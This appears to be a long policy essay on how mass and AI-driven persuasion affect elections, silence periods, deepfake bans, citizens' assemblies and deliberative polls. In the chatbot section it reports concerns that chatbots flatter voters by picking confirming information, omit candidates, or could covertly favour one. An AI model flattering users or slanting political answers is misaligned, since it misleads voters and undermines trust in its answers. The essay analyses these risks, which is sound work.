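Early voting weakens a silence period because some people vote before it begins. If the effects of persuasion halve every two days, and 40 percent of voters have already voted when a two-day silence starts, the silence halves the effect on the other 60 percent. That reduces the total effect by 30 percent, compared with 50 percent if everyone voted on election day. Australia bans election advertising on television and radio from the end of the Wednesday before a Saturday election, by which time millions of people have usually voted.

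A longer silence period would cover more early voters, but it would also shorten the campaign for everyone. In the United States, people were already voting by October 5, 2026, about four weeks before election day. Campaigns in many states can also find out who has requested a postal ballot and time a message to arrive when that person is likely to fill in the ballot.

Foreign governments can ignore silence periods. On the first morning of Slovakia's silence period, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of trying to secure a PS victory through blackmail and bribery. The next evening, Russian state television broadcast an interview in which Harabin suggested that the election was rigged. The Slovak foreign ministry summoned the Russian ambassador but could do little else.

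Private messages are hard to police even when the sender is local. The Slovak Supreme Administrative Court's *SMS messages and social media messages addressed to voters* concerns a mayor who won by one vote after sending messages during the silence period that asked for support and invited people to a light snack. The court found that this could break the law and that judges should adapt old rules to online campaigning. The ruling is a useful precedent for very close races, but it will not help against a sender like "Gabika Ha", whom investigators couldn't identify.

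### Chatbots keep talking

Silence periods restrict people who approach voters, so they largely do not cover a voter who asks a chatbot for advice on the morning of the election.

Voters in the American midterms of November 2026 used chatbots to help them decide how to vote. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It had once declined to discuss politics with him, but this time it offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose, while adding that it shouldn't tell him how to vote. Other voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for races with little news coverage.

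One risk is that chatbots will flatter voters. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select information that supports the way a person already leans, leaving them more confident but not much better informed. This would harden opinions more than change them, and make voters harder for anyone else to persuade, including an honest opponent.

Another risk is that chatbots give voters wrong information. The day before the election, McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) is more reassuring about accuracy. In its tests of ChatGPT and Google's AI search, 7 to 8 percent of answers contained a factual error in autumn 2025, and none of 402 did in early 2026. But the tests used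 a fixed set of questions about three states, and accurate answers can still mislead. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate 89 percent of the time.

An omission like this can reduce a minor candidate's vote without anyone intending it. The total effect is hard to estimate. About half of American adults now use chatbots, but Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic suggesting that users ask for a voting recommendation in very few conversations.

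Existing silence laws probably don't cover chatbots' answers to voters. France bans campaign messages to the public, and a private answer to one person's question is not obviously a public message. The older text of the Slovak act defines campaigning as activity by parties, candidates and registered groups for which someone would usually pay. A company whose chatbot answered questions impartially would fall outside that definition. If the chatbot secretly favored a candidate, that might be very hard to detect within a two-day silence period.

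The silence may even make chatbots more influential, because voters hear less from everyone else.

A government could also require chatbots to stop answering election questions during a silence period. Google's AI search partly did this around February 2, 2026, in the middle of States United's study, when it began answering many election questions with only a list of links. Before the change, 56 percent of its answers mentioned the state's official election website. Afterwards, none of the link-only answers did. Silencing chatbots completely would stop some bad advice, but this change suggests it would also leave people without help finding out when and how to vote when they need it.

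### Banning synthetic content before elections

Several countries now restrict synthetic content, but not other campaigning, for a fixed time before a vote. South Korea's election law bans campaigning with realistic AI-generated video, images or audio in the 90 days before an election. Violators face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won. The ban covers even labeled content and candidates' imitations of themselves. In 2022, Yoon Suk Yeol's presidential campaign used an AI version of him to answer voters' questions, which the law would now forbid during those 90 days.

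South Korea's election commission reported 388 violations around the 2024 parliamentary election and more than 10,000 around the June 2025 presidential election. The increase may reflect better tools, more searching by officials, or both. The figures show that officials can find and remove a large amount of material, but also that many people broke the rules despite the threat of prison. The number of posts removed doesn't measure how many voters had already seen them.

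In 2024, Brazil's electoral court banned deepfakes (realistic fakes of a person's image or voice) in campaigning and required labels on other AI-generated material. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose their place on the ballot or their office. For the October 2026 elections, the court added a blackout on new synthetic content about candidates from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. It also barred chatbots from recommending candidates, even to users who ask. This rule is narrower than complete silence because chatbots can still explain how to vote.

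Brazil's penalties give candidates a strong reason to obey, but they do not deter anonymous supporters. Enforcement also depends on courts across the country judging individual complaints, often within hours. Strict rules can also drive out honest campaigning. For example, Google stopped selling political advertisements in Brazil in 2024 after the electoral court imposed new duties on platforms.

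Deepfake bans hinder manipulation with less harm to honest argument than general silence periods do, because they target impersonation and leave ordinary persuasion alone. They are designed for material like the Slovak recording. But they do almost nothing about persuasive text chats, which don't need to impersonate anyone.

### The free-speech objection

The strongest legal argument against silence periods comes from *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), in which the US Supreme Court considered the conviction of a newspaper editor who had published an editorial on election day. Alabama argued that its ban protected voters from last-minute charges that nobody could answer. The court replied that people could still make such charges the day before, and that the law then made it a crime to answer them on the only day left. Critics made essentially the same argument about Slovakia's silence period almost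 60 years later.

Restrictions on synthetic content face similar trouble in the United States. California banned materially deceptive election content in the 120 days before a vote, but a federal judge struck the law down in 2025 after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris challenged it. A rule that catches convincing fakes but spares satire is hard to write, and a hurried official may mistake one for the other.

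Vague bans can also cover trivial speech. Slovenian authorities once prosecuted someone for writing "Great interview! Worth reading!" on Facebook during the silence period. The country's Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2016, ruling that not every opinion is propaganda.

Defenders reply that a silence period is short, applies equally to every party, and leaves everything published earlier available. Hungary's Constitutional Court accepted part of this argument in 2007, when it upheld the silence period but struck down the ban on polls. The claim of equal treatment is less convincing, though, when foreign governments and anonymous accounts keep campaigning, because the burden then falls mostly on people who obey the law.

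Lawmakers could reduce that problem by restricting paid promotion and new accusations in the last two days while protecting replies. The French rule against raising new controversies too late already does part of this. A right to answer would have let Slovak broadcasters report that the recording was fake without worrying whether this helped PS. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a reply, and campaigns would try to pass off new attacks as answers to old ones. But that is a smaller risk than leaving a false accusation unanswered on television until the polls close.

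## Do citizens' assemblies escape mass persuasion?

Citizens' assemblies escape some mass persuasion. A campaign has almost no way to single out members before a lottery picks them, and organizers can partly shield them afterwards. But members arrive with opinions that mass persuasion may already have changed, and they rely heavily on evidence that someone else selects. Most assemblies only make recommendations, so anyone who loses there can try again with ministers, lawmakers or voters.

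### Choosing the topic

A persuader who can't influence an assembly's conclusions may still influence which topic it considers. Ni Shuilleabhain (2026), who chaired Ireland's assembly on biodiversity loss, notes in *Reflections from the Chair* that the government specified the topic, as it had for earlier assemblies. A campaign that makes a subject look urgent, with real or fake supporters, could therefore get an assembly to take it up.

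In the German-speaking part of Belgium, which has about 80,000 people and its own parliament, a permanent Citizens' Council chooses the topics for citizens' assemblies. Its 24 members have all served in an earlier assembly, according to Mehr Demokratie's *45 ideas on the future of housing*. In January 2023 the council chose the integration of immigrants, which members of the public had proposed, and let the assembly narrow it down (Mehr Demokratie's *You can never do enough for integration*). Giving the council this choice keeps politicians from avoiding awkward subjects, but it also means that a persuader who wants a topic on the agenda has only 24 people to convince.

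### What the lottery protects

Suppose a region with a million voters draws an assembly of 100, so each voter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a seat. The campaign in the earlier example, which reached 100,000 people and gained 2,000 lasting votes, would on average have reached about ten future members and changed one member's vote in every five such assemblies. Nobody knows who the members will be before the draw, so the campaign couldn't increase its effect by targeting them, as it could by targeting pivotal voters in a plurality district.

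Choosing an assembly's members at random does not remove the effect of persuasion on the public as a whole. If persuasion raises public support for a policy from 50 to 54 percent, the expected split among 100 members also moves from 50–50 to 54–46. Likewise, a shift of 2,000 votes in a million corresponds to an expected shift of 0.2 votes in 100.

The actual split varies from draw to draw, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or five members. The table shows how this variation affects the chance that supporters start with a majority, assuming a simple lottery in which everyone selected accepts.

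| Public support | Result of a referendum | Chance that more than 50 of 100 members support the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 46 percent | Fails | 18 percent |
| 48 percent | Fails | 31 percent |
| 50 percent | Tie | 46 percent |
| 54 percent | Passes | 76 percent |
| 60 percent | Passes | 97 percent |

Random selection makes a persuader's success less certain, but it also makes small gains in public support more useful. A campaign that raised support from 46 to 48 percent would still lose a referendum, but its chance of starting with a majority in the assembly would rise from about one in five to almost one in three. Random selection affects honest campaigns in the same way. Chance matters more in smaller assemblies. Those in German-speaking Belgium have 25 to 50 members, and with 25 the standard deviation of members' initial support is ten percentage points.

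The length of an assembly gives some extra protection. Ireland's biodiversity assembly met from May 2022 to January 2023. If an AI conversation had changed someone's mind just before the draw, most of the effect would probably have faded by the final vote, judging by follow-ups five to ten months after Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

### Who accepts the invitation?

Organizers of citizens' assemblies can't force anyone to serve, so they invite a large random sample and then draw the members by lottery from those who volunteer. For an assembly in Dublin, they wrote to 14,000 households (Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members*). Often only a few percent of invitations lead to a volunteer.

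*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) describes how people who volunteer for citizens' assemblies skew towards certain groups, and graduates are a common example. Pay may also affect who volunteers. Ireland's 2016–2018 assembly covered travel and part of childcare costs but paid nothing for members' time or lost wages.

When few people accept invitations, a campaign can skew the pool of volunteers by mobilizing its supporters. Suppose organizers write to 10,000 people who are evenly split on a policy, and 3 percent of each side volunteer, giving 150 supporters and 150 opponents. If a campaign persuades another 150 supporters to volunteer, the pool has 300 supporters and 150 opponents, and the expected split in an assembly of 100 becomes 67–33.

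A campaign would have difficulty finding the people who received an invitation letter, but it could tell all its followers to accept if one arrives. A movement that one person in 100 follows could expect about 140 of Dublin's 14,000 letters to reach its followers. A chatbot company could identify recipients more easily, because some will ask a chatbot whether the letter is genuine.

Recruiters are another weak point. Interviewers for Ireland's 2016–2018 assembly were supposed to find members by knocking on doors, but The Journal reported that one recruiter phoned seven people found through friends and family. An internal audit concluded that the problem affected only the January 2018 meeting. By then the assembly had already voted on abortion, its most contentious subject, and the health minister rejected an attempt to link the error to the coming referendum (Irish Examiner's *Citizens’ Assembly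 chair rejects criticism of 8th report*). But seven like-minded people in a group of 99 could decide a close vote.

### Lying to win a seat

Organizers use quotas to correct for a skewed pool. They might require a panel of 40 to include between 19 and 21 women, with similar rules for age, education and sometimes opinion on the topic. A selection algorithm then picks a panel that satisfies all the quotas.

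Finding even one such panel can be a hard computing problem. Older programs filled the seats one at a time and gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) introduced Leximin, an algorithm that makes the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In one real pool, 312 people volunteered for 35 seats, an average chance of 11.2 percent. The older program gave at least one of them no more than a 0.32 percent chance, while Leximin gave everyone at least 6.7 percent. Several organizations now use Leximin.

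A quota on opinions blocks the mobilization described above, since extra volunteers on one side can't win that side more seats. But it gives people a reason to lie about which side they are on. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with numbers based on a real pool. To match the population, a panel of ten on climate policy must have eight members who are more concerned about climate change and two who are less concerned. Of 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and four are less concerned.

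An honest volunteer from the larger group has about an 8 percent chance of a seat, since 96 people compete for 8 seats. A volunteer who pretends to be less concerned competes with four others for two seats and has a 40 percent chance. Organizers have no way to check whether volunteers are telling the truth. If 16 people told the same lie, they would make up 16 of the 20 candidates for those two seats and win 1.6 of them on average, leaving 0.4 for the real minority.

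Volunteers can gain even more by lying when a panel has several quotas. Suppose a panel of ten needs five graduates and five non-graduates, and also five people who are concerned about the climate and five who aren't. Most volunteers are concerned graduates. A few are unconcerned graduates, a few are concerned non-graduates, and none are unconcerned non-graduates.

The five non-graduates on the panel must then all be concerned. They fill every place for concerned people, so all five graduates must be unconcerned. The concerned graduates, who are most of the pool, can't serve. If one of them claims to be an unconcerned non-graduate, a panel that includes this person has room for one honest concerned graduate. Leximin therefore puts the liar on every panel, because this gives the other concerned graduates the best possible chance of serving.

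Flanigan and colleagues prove that Leximin can guarantee a liar a seat in this way no matter how many people volunteer. In their simulations on eight real pools, a volunteer who claimed the scarcest version of every characteristic could do very well against Leximin. This strategy requires no knowledge of the algorithm, and a campaign could explain it to its followers in a sentence.

Researchers have since found better algorithms. One approach keeps the largest chance as small as possible. It resists lying well, but in all eight pools it gave at least one volunteer no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which minimizes the sum of two ratios:

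**highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance**

If the average chance is 10 percent, the highest 40 percent and the lowest 5 percent, the sum is 40/10 + 10/5 = 6. Bringing either extreme closer to the average lowers the sum. In most of the real pools tested, Goldilocks kept both the highest and the lowest chance close to the best achievable.

de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, instead give every valid panel the same probability. The result is the same as drawing names at random, checking the quotas and starting again until a panel satisfies them, although their program is much faster. It worked for 78 of 86 real selection problems. It also makes the outcome as unpredictable as the quotas allow, which some theorists of sortition value as an obstacle to bribery.

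Recruiting more volunteers makes lying less rewarding under most selection algorithms, because each liar competes with more people. Flanigan and colleagues estimate that even doubling today's pools would greatly reduce the gain, though not under Leximin. This work examines what liars could gain but does not show that any campaign has tried this. The risk would grow if assemblies made more important decisions.

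Organizers could also cheat. To prevent this, some publish an anonymized list of possible panels, usually 1,000, and then draw one in public, as Baharav and Flanigan explain. Volunteers can count how many of the panels include them and work out their chance of being chosen.

### Lobbying the members

Once the draw is done, a campaign has only the assembly's 100 members to persuade. If they are split 54–46, changing five minds reverses the majority. The earlier campaign needed at least $180,000 to move 1,501 votes in a region of a million. The same budget would provide $1,800 per member, enough to pay for a good deal of research on each.

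AI's low cost matters much less here, since a lobbyist with that budget can afford to send humans. A single conversation with each member might not be enough either. If it changed 5 percent of votes, talking to all 54 members of the majority would win over about three. The effect could be far larger on an unfamiliar subject, and one that matched the 21 points in Velez and colleagues' open conversations would win over about 11 of the 54.

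This has been a concern in Ireland since its first such national body, the Constitutional Convention of 2012–2014. It had 66 members from the general public, and the organizers at first kept their names secret. People objected that anonymity made the convention harder to trust, so the members agreed to publish some details. The chairman, Tom Arnold, then warned lobby groups that bombarding members "may affect your chances of speaking to the convention", according to The Journal's *Lobby groups warned over intensive lobbying of constitutional convention* (2012).

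The next assembly turned the warning into a rule. Anyone who contacted a member to influence their views was automatically excluded from taking part (Citizens' Assembly's *About the 2016 – 2018 Citizens' Assembly*). Organizers published members' names and general areas but no other personal details. Members agreed not to discuss the subject in interviews or on social media while the assembly was considering it, which gave persuaders less information to use. They also voted by secret ballot, which discourages bribery.

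The rule hinders manipulation fairly well without hindering honest argument. A farmers' union or a church can still send a submission or ask to speak, but it has to make its case where opponents can hear and answer it. However, exclusion only deters groups that want to be heard. It wouldn't deter a foreign government, or someone who runs a fake account that befriends a member by pretending to share their hobbies. Keeping members' names secret until after the final vote would protect them better, if the public would accept it.

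### Who controls the evidence?

The people who choose the evidence can influence an assembly more easily than any outside campaign. They reach every member, and the vote often follows within weeks, so the effect has little time to fade. By the working formula, a biased program of evidence that shifted opinion by five points would change five votes out of 100, enough to reverse a 54–46 split.

In Ireland's 2016–2018 assembly, academics and practitioners recommended expert speakers, and a steering group of the chair and elected members had to approve them. These advisers also helped the chair and the secretariat choose speakers from advocacy groups. The prime minister nominates the chair, who oversees the program and, with the secretariat, drafts recommendations for members to revise and vote on. Ni Shuilleabhain acknowledges that "a lot of power comes with the role" and argues that others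 should keep it under review.

She describes using that power to widen the range of views. Before the first full weekend, she went to a national agricultural show to invite farm groups, which had reason to see biodiversity policy as a threat. All the national farming associations later presented to the assembly. Members also got a session on the legal rights of nature added to the program. Her account is useful evidence of how a chair works, but she is not the best judge of her own neutrality.

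Observers of France's climate convention of 2019–2020 reached mixed conclusions. Its 150 members heard from think tanks, lawmakers, ecologists and industry leaders, according to DW. *Deliberating on climate action* (2021) reports that technical and legal experts contributed heavily, that members were in close contact with the steering board, and that an emphasis on consensus left little room for dissent. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the steering bodies' input was significant but did not take away the members' freedom of choice.

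One safeguard is to let members call witnesses themselves. DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly* recommends this for at least some of the speakers. Bürgerrat's *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* says the assembly selects its experts in the Belgian model, while Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) says the parliament's permanent secretary invites them. Both may be true if members choose the experts and the secretary sends the invitations.

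Publicity also helps, because members can only ask for witnesses they have heard of. Ireland streams the main sessions live and publishes the documents, so outsiders can notice a missing argument while there is still time to add it.

### Asking a chatbot at home

Members are at home for most of the months an assembly runs. The biodiversity assembly met on five weekends and one or two other days over about eight months. Phones were discouraged at its tables, and members of Ireland's earlier assembly on gender equality agreed not to use mobile devices during sessions (Citizens' Assembly's *Key Principles, Rules and Procedures*). These limits don't apply between meetings, when a member may well ask a chatbot to explain a confusing presentation.

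Hidden persuasion had little effect in Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment, where the subject seldom came up and the AI's arguments were short. Neither limit would apply to an assembly member using a chatbot to work through a long reading list. If half of the 100 members discussed the topic with the same biased chatbot, and it shifted their vote by ten percentage points, five votes would change. The bias could be unintentional, as a model may leave out one side's best argument.

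A ban on using chatbots at home would be nearly impossible to enforce, and it would take a useful tool away from members who find the material difficult. Organizers could instead provide their own chatbot. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes the first German assembly to have a purpose-built chatbot, held in a medium-sized town in North Rhine-Westphalia. Researchers filled the chatbot's database with the experts' material, and members could question it at any time.

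Giving members a chatbot that answers only from the experts' material makes it harder for an outside company to slip in arguments, although the underlying model can still misstate the material or use it selectively. It also gives more power to whoever chose the experts, because members' follow-up questions are now answered from those experts' material too. Publishing the chatbot's answers would let both sides check them, which nobody can do with a member's private conversations.

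The University of Bath's *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions* discusses using language models to write briefings or stand in for experts. A biased briefing would reach all 100 members at once, so briefings written by a model need more careful checking than its answer to one person's question.

### After the recommendation

In British Columbia, 160 people chosen by lottery spent most of 2004 studying electoral systems. They voted 146 to 7 to replace plurality voting with a proportional system based on ranked ballots. In a May 2005 referendum, 57.7 percent of voters agreed, but the government had required 60 percent. It held a second referendum in 2009, after organized campaigns on both sides, and support fell to 39 percent.

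The campaigns may not explain the whole fall, because the wording of the question changed too. But the assembly's near-unanimous support did not protect its proposal. The 160 members had spent months learning about the system together, and most voters had not.

Ireland's 2016–2018 citizens' assembly heard from lawyers, doctors, advocacy groups and people with personal experience (Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026)). In 2017, 64 percent of the members who voted favored making abortion available without restricting the reasons for it. The following year, 66.4 percent of voters voted to repeal the constitutional ban.

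The similar figures suggest that the assembly was a good guide to public opinion, at least on this question. They don't show that the assembly caused the result, and the referendum was open to ordinary persuasion. About two weeks before the vote, Facebook blocked foreign ads about the referendum and Google stopped taking all referendum ads.

In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments that grew out of the gender equality assembly. About 68 percent voted against widening the constitution's definition of the family, and 74 percent against replacing its passage on women's duties in the home with one on care. The government had changed the assembly's proposals, so voters never voted on what the assembly had recommended. Members wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care, while the government's text required it only to "strive" to do so.

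When a referendum follows an assembly, opponents can stop a proposal by winning at either stage, as with Nevada's two votes. The assembly may reject a bad proposal that a manipulative campaign could have persuaded voters to pass. But it doesn't protect a good proposal, because a campaign can defeat it in the referendum by switching the same number of votes as it would have needed without an assembly.

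France did not hold a referendum, but its convention's proposals still had to pass through the government and parliament. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit them "without filters", and committed to 146 of the 149. In its *Climate law analysis*, the climate consultancy Carbone 4 found that lawmakers included 18 unchanged, left out 26, and included the rest only in part. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, give a more favorable assessment, finding that 20 percent of the recommendations were implemented and another 51 percent were implemented in modified form.

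They also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed proposals. An industry that had failed to convince the 150 citizens could still lobby the ministries, where it already had contacts. Wider public support might have made the proposals harder to weaken, but Giraudet and colleagues found that the convention generated little.

German-speaking Belgium tries to prevent this quiet dilution. The assemblies' recommendations aren't binding, but parliament must debate them twice within a year, and the permanent council monitors what happens next. These steps make ignoring a recommendation more embarrassing. The council organized six assemblies in its first five years, according to The Digest's *The Ostbelgien Model*, but Mehr Demokratie notes that there is no official count of how many recommendations parliament has carried out.

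### Should assemblies make binding decisions?

An assembly with the final say would avoid the referendum campaign and the lobbying of ministers. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* notes that assemblies can have such power, but the vast majority have only contributed to policymaking.

In *Against Elections* (2014), the philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues for giving binding power to assemblies chosen by lottery. He writes that most voters know too little to hold politicians to account, so powerful interests can capture politicians, partly by paying for their campaigns. He would replace the elected legislature with a couple of dozen single-subject ones, covering areas such as health or transport. Each would have about 300 members, chosen by lottery for three years, who would not have to win elections or raise money for them.

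Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who observed the French convention, argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that a lottery can represent people at least as democratically as an election, because it gives everyone an equal chance to govern, while elections favor people who are ambitious, well connected or good at campaigning. She also argues that ordinary citizens can make laws, given time and good information.

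Both proposals would make mass persuasion less useful but lobbying more worthwhile. Guerrero's 300 legislators would be known targets for three years, whereas most current assemblies meet for several weekends. They would also have to return to ordinary jobs afterwards, and a company could offer them better ones. Elected politicians face the same temptation, so the fair comparison is with them.

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont objects that a binding assembly would require millions of people to defer to a few whom they did not choose and cannot remove. The members resemble the public when they arrive, but the process is meant to let them change their minds, and once they do, they no longer hold the public's views. Lafont would use assemblies to inform and provoke public debate, and leave decisions to institutions that citizens can influence.

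Her objection also matters for resilience, because a resilient institution must be able to correct a manipulated decision. Voters can punish a party that passed a bad law, but they couldn't punish an assembly that a biased chair or a clever lobbyist had misled, because it would already have disbanded. Defenders of sortition reply that members who never face reelection are freer to vote as they think right, and that courts or another assembly could review their work.

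Requiring a second, newly drawn assembly to confirm each decision would strengthen that reply. A lobbyist who had spent months cultivating the first 100 members would have to start again with 100 new ones. Unpopular policies would also be less likely to pass by chance. If members voted according to the views they arrived with, a policy with 46 percent public support would win a majority in both assemblies only about 3 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for one. But a policy with 54 percent support would win both only 58 percent of the time, so many popular reforms would fail. People who objected to the result would also still have no one to vote out.

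## Does structured deliberation make opinions harder to manipulate?

There is very little evidence that structured deliberation makes opinions harder to manipulate. Structured deliberation is moderated discussion among people who disagree, using balanced information. Studies show that it changes people's opinions and can bring supporters of opposing parties closer together, but this doesn't show that the new opinions resist later persuasion. The best follow-up study found that most of the changes had faded within ten months.

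Deliberation can still protect a decision if the decision comes soon afterwards, or if a small panel can pass on what it learned to everyone else before they vote.

### America in One Room

In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to discuss the issues, and then survey them again. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, participants do not make a joint recommendation, and they give their final answers in private.

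*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals. They read arguments for and against each one, talked in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. A control group of 844 people answered the same surveys but stayed at home.

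Republicans and Democrats began far apart on 26 of the proposals, and their average positions moved closer on 22 of them. Republican support for accepting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62 to 21 percent. The control group's opinions barely changed.

Participants also came to dislike the other party less. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. People who started with the most extreme policy views warmed the most.

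But less polarization does not prove better judgment. On refugees, Republicans moved a long way towards the Democrats, while Democrats moved further in the direction they already leaned. Either a strong argument for accepting refugees or a slanted briefing could have this effect. The organizers tried to prevent slant by having experts with opposing views check the materials, and over 90 percent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. On economic questions, participants became more conservative on average, so opinion did not always move left.

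### Ten months later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again in July 2020 (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). They combined answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). In the table, a negative number is a move to the left.

| Issue area | Change after the weekend | Change after ten months | Share remaining |
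|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | −1.17 | −0.34 | 29% |
| Foreign policy | −1.00 | −0.16 | 16% |
| Economy | +0.53 | +0.07 | 13% |
| Health care | −0.23 | −0.22 | 96% |
| Environment | −0.13 | +0.07 | None |
| All 26 proposals | −0.27 | −0.09 | 33% |

The weekend may not have caused even the remaining third, because it seemed to disappear when the researchers compared participants with the control group. The warmer feelings towards the other party largely faded too.

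In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 14 percent of the effect of an AI conversation remained after five to ten months. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different measures, but a weekend of deliberation does not seem to have changed policy views much more durably than one AI conversation.

The participants had gone home to a bitter presidential campaign and a pandemic. The campaign may have persuaded them to return to their old views, or they may have forgotten the arguments they had heard in Dallas. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would be a failure to resist persuasion.

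Their votes are harder to interpret. Shortly before the 2020 election, participants favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Deliberation probably explains only part of this difference, because the participants had been more liberal from the start. After adjusting for people's earlier views and backgrounds, Fishkin and colleagues estimated that the opinion changes in Dallas had raised the chance of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points. This estimate assumes that no unmeasured factor affected both the opinion changes and the vote.

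Participants also followed the campaign more closely than the control group did, and ten months after Dallas they were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. Fishkin and colleagues call this a civic awakening. It could raise or lower resistance to manipulation. Better-informed voters may recognize false claims more easily, but people who follow a campaign closely also hear more of its messages. Participants' votes also matched their policy views more closely, which might make them easier to persuade with policy arguments, whether sound or misleading.

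Fishkin and colleagues argue that it is not a problem if the effects of deliberation fade when its purpose is to advise a government, because the advice should reflect what people think while the arguments are fresh. The same applies to a citizens' assembly, which should vote before its members go home. A persuader then has little time to undo the effects of deliberation, even if the members would have been easy to persuade a year later.

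### Testing resistance directly

A direct test would have some people deliberate and others not, and then, a few weeks later, try to change both groups' minds with the same misleading messages. America in One Room did not do this. The Danish study *Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening* asked about 90 people for their opinions four times, the last a month after they deliberated. Such surveys can show whether opinions are stable when no one is trying to change them, but not whether they would withstand a campaign.

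Two older studies come closer to answering this question. In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson gave people an article about campaign finance that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. The slant affected people who did not discuss the article and people who discussed it only with others who had read the same version. It did not affect people in groups that included readers of both versions. So talking to people with other information can undo manipulation, at least when the manipulation comes before the discussion.

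In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Dennis Chong and James Druckman exposed people to competing messages at different times. Most were influenced mainly by the latest message, but those who had thought carefully about the earlier one tended to stick with it. This offers some evidence that deliberated opinions resist persuasion. But the participants thought alone instead of deliberating in groups, and careful thought seemed to protect whichever message came first, so it could make people harder to correct if a manipulator reached them first.

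Cost is probably one reason direct tests are rare. Suppose an AI conversation moves people by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and earlier deliberation would cut that to 5. If people's answers have a standard deviation of about 20 points, a study would need roughly 2,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Half of them, about twice as many people as went to Dallas, would have to deliberate first.

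### Why unstructured discussion can backfire

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the idea of group polarization, in which like-minded people adopt more extreme views after talking to each other. According to Fishkin and colleagues, Sunstein's work identifies two causes. Members hear mostly arguments for the side they already favor, and they adjust their views to fit in with the group.

For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from two cities in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Each small group contained people from only one city. After discussing climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, the Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members of the same group also became more alike in their views.

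A persuader could exploit this by giving a few members of a like-minded group a new argument and letting them spread it. Deliberative polls try to prevent polarization in several ways:

- Balanced briefings supply arguments that nobody in the group would have thought of.
- Moderators make sure the group discusses both sides, and hide their own opinions.
- Private questionnaires reduce the pressure to agree, since members never have to announce a final position.
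- Mixed groups let people hear an argument from someone who believes it. They may also explain the warmer feelings, because working with opponents as equals on a shared task tends to reduce prejudice.

Polls usually combine these, so it is hard to say which matters most. Fishkin and colleagues note that when earlier polls separated the parts, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Mixed groups may not be essential, though. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015) grouped Finns with others who shared their views on immigration, but gave them moderators, discussion rules and balanced information. The groups did not become more extreme, and people who opposed immigration became more tolerant.

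### A panel that advises every voter

Few voters will spend a weekend deliberating, but a small group can do it on their behalf. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of 18 to 24 voters, chosen to reflect the state's population, studies one ballot measure for up to five days. The state then prints the panel's findings in the official pamphlet it sends to every registered voter.

According to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission*, the panel normally gives supporters and opponents equal time, and both can comment on its draft arguments before it files them. It writes a statement for the measure, one against it and a list of key findings, each no longer than 250 words.

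One of the first panels, in 2010, considered Measure 73, which proposed longer minimum sentences for repeated sex crimes and jail for repeated drunk driving. According to *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens’ Initiative Reviews can improve voters’ decision-making* (Gastil, 2017), September polls put support at 67 to 73 percent, but the panel opposed the measure by 21 to 3. In an online experiment, reading the panel's statement doubled the number of voters who at least leaned against the measure, though it still passed. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* (Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, 2018) also reports a telephone survey that linked reading the statement with voting differently, but some of the survey's results were mixed.

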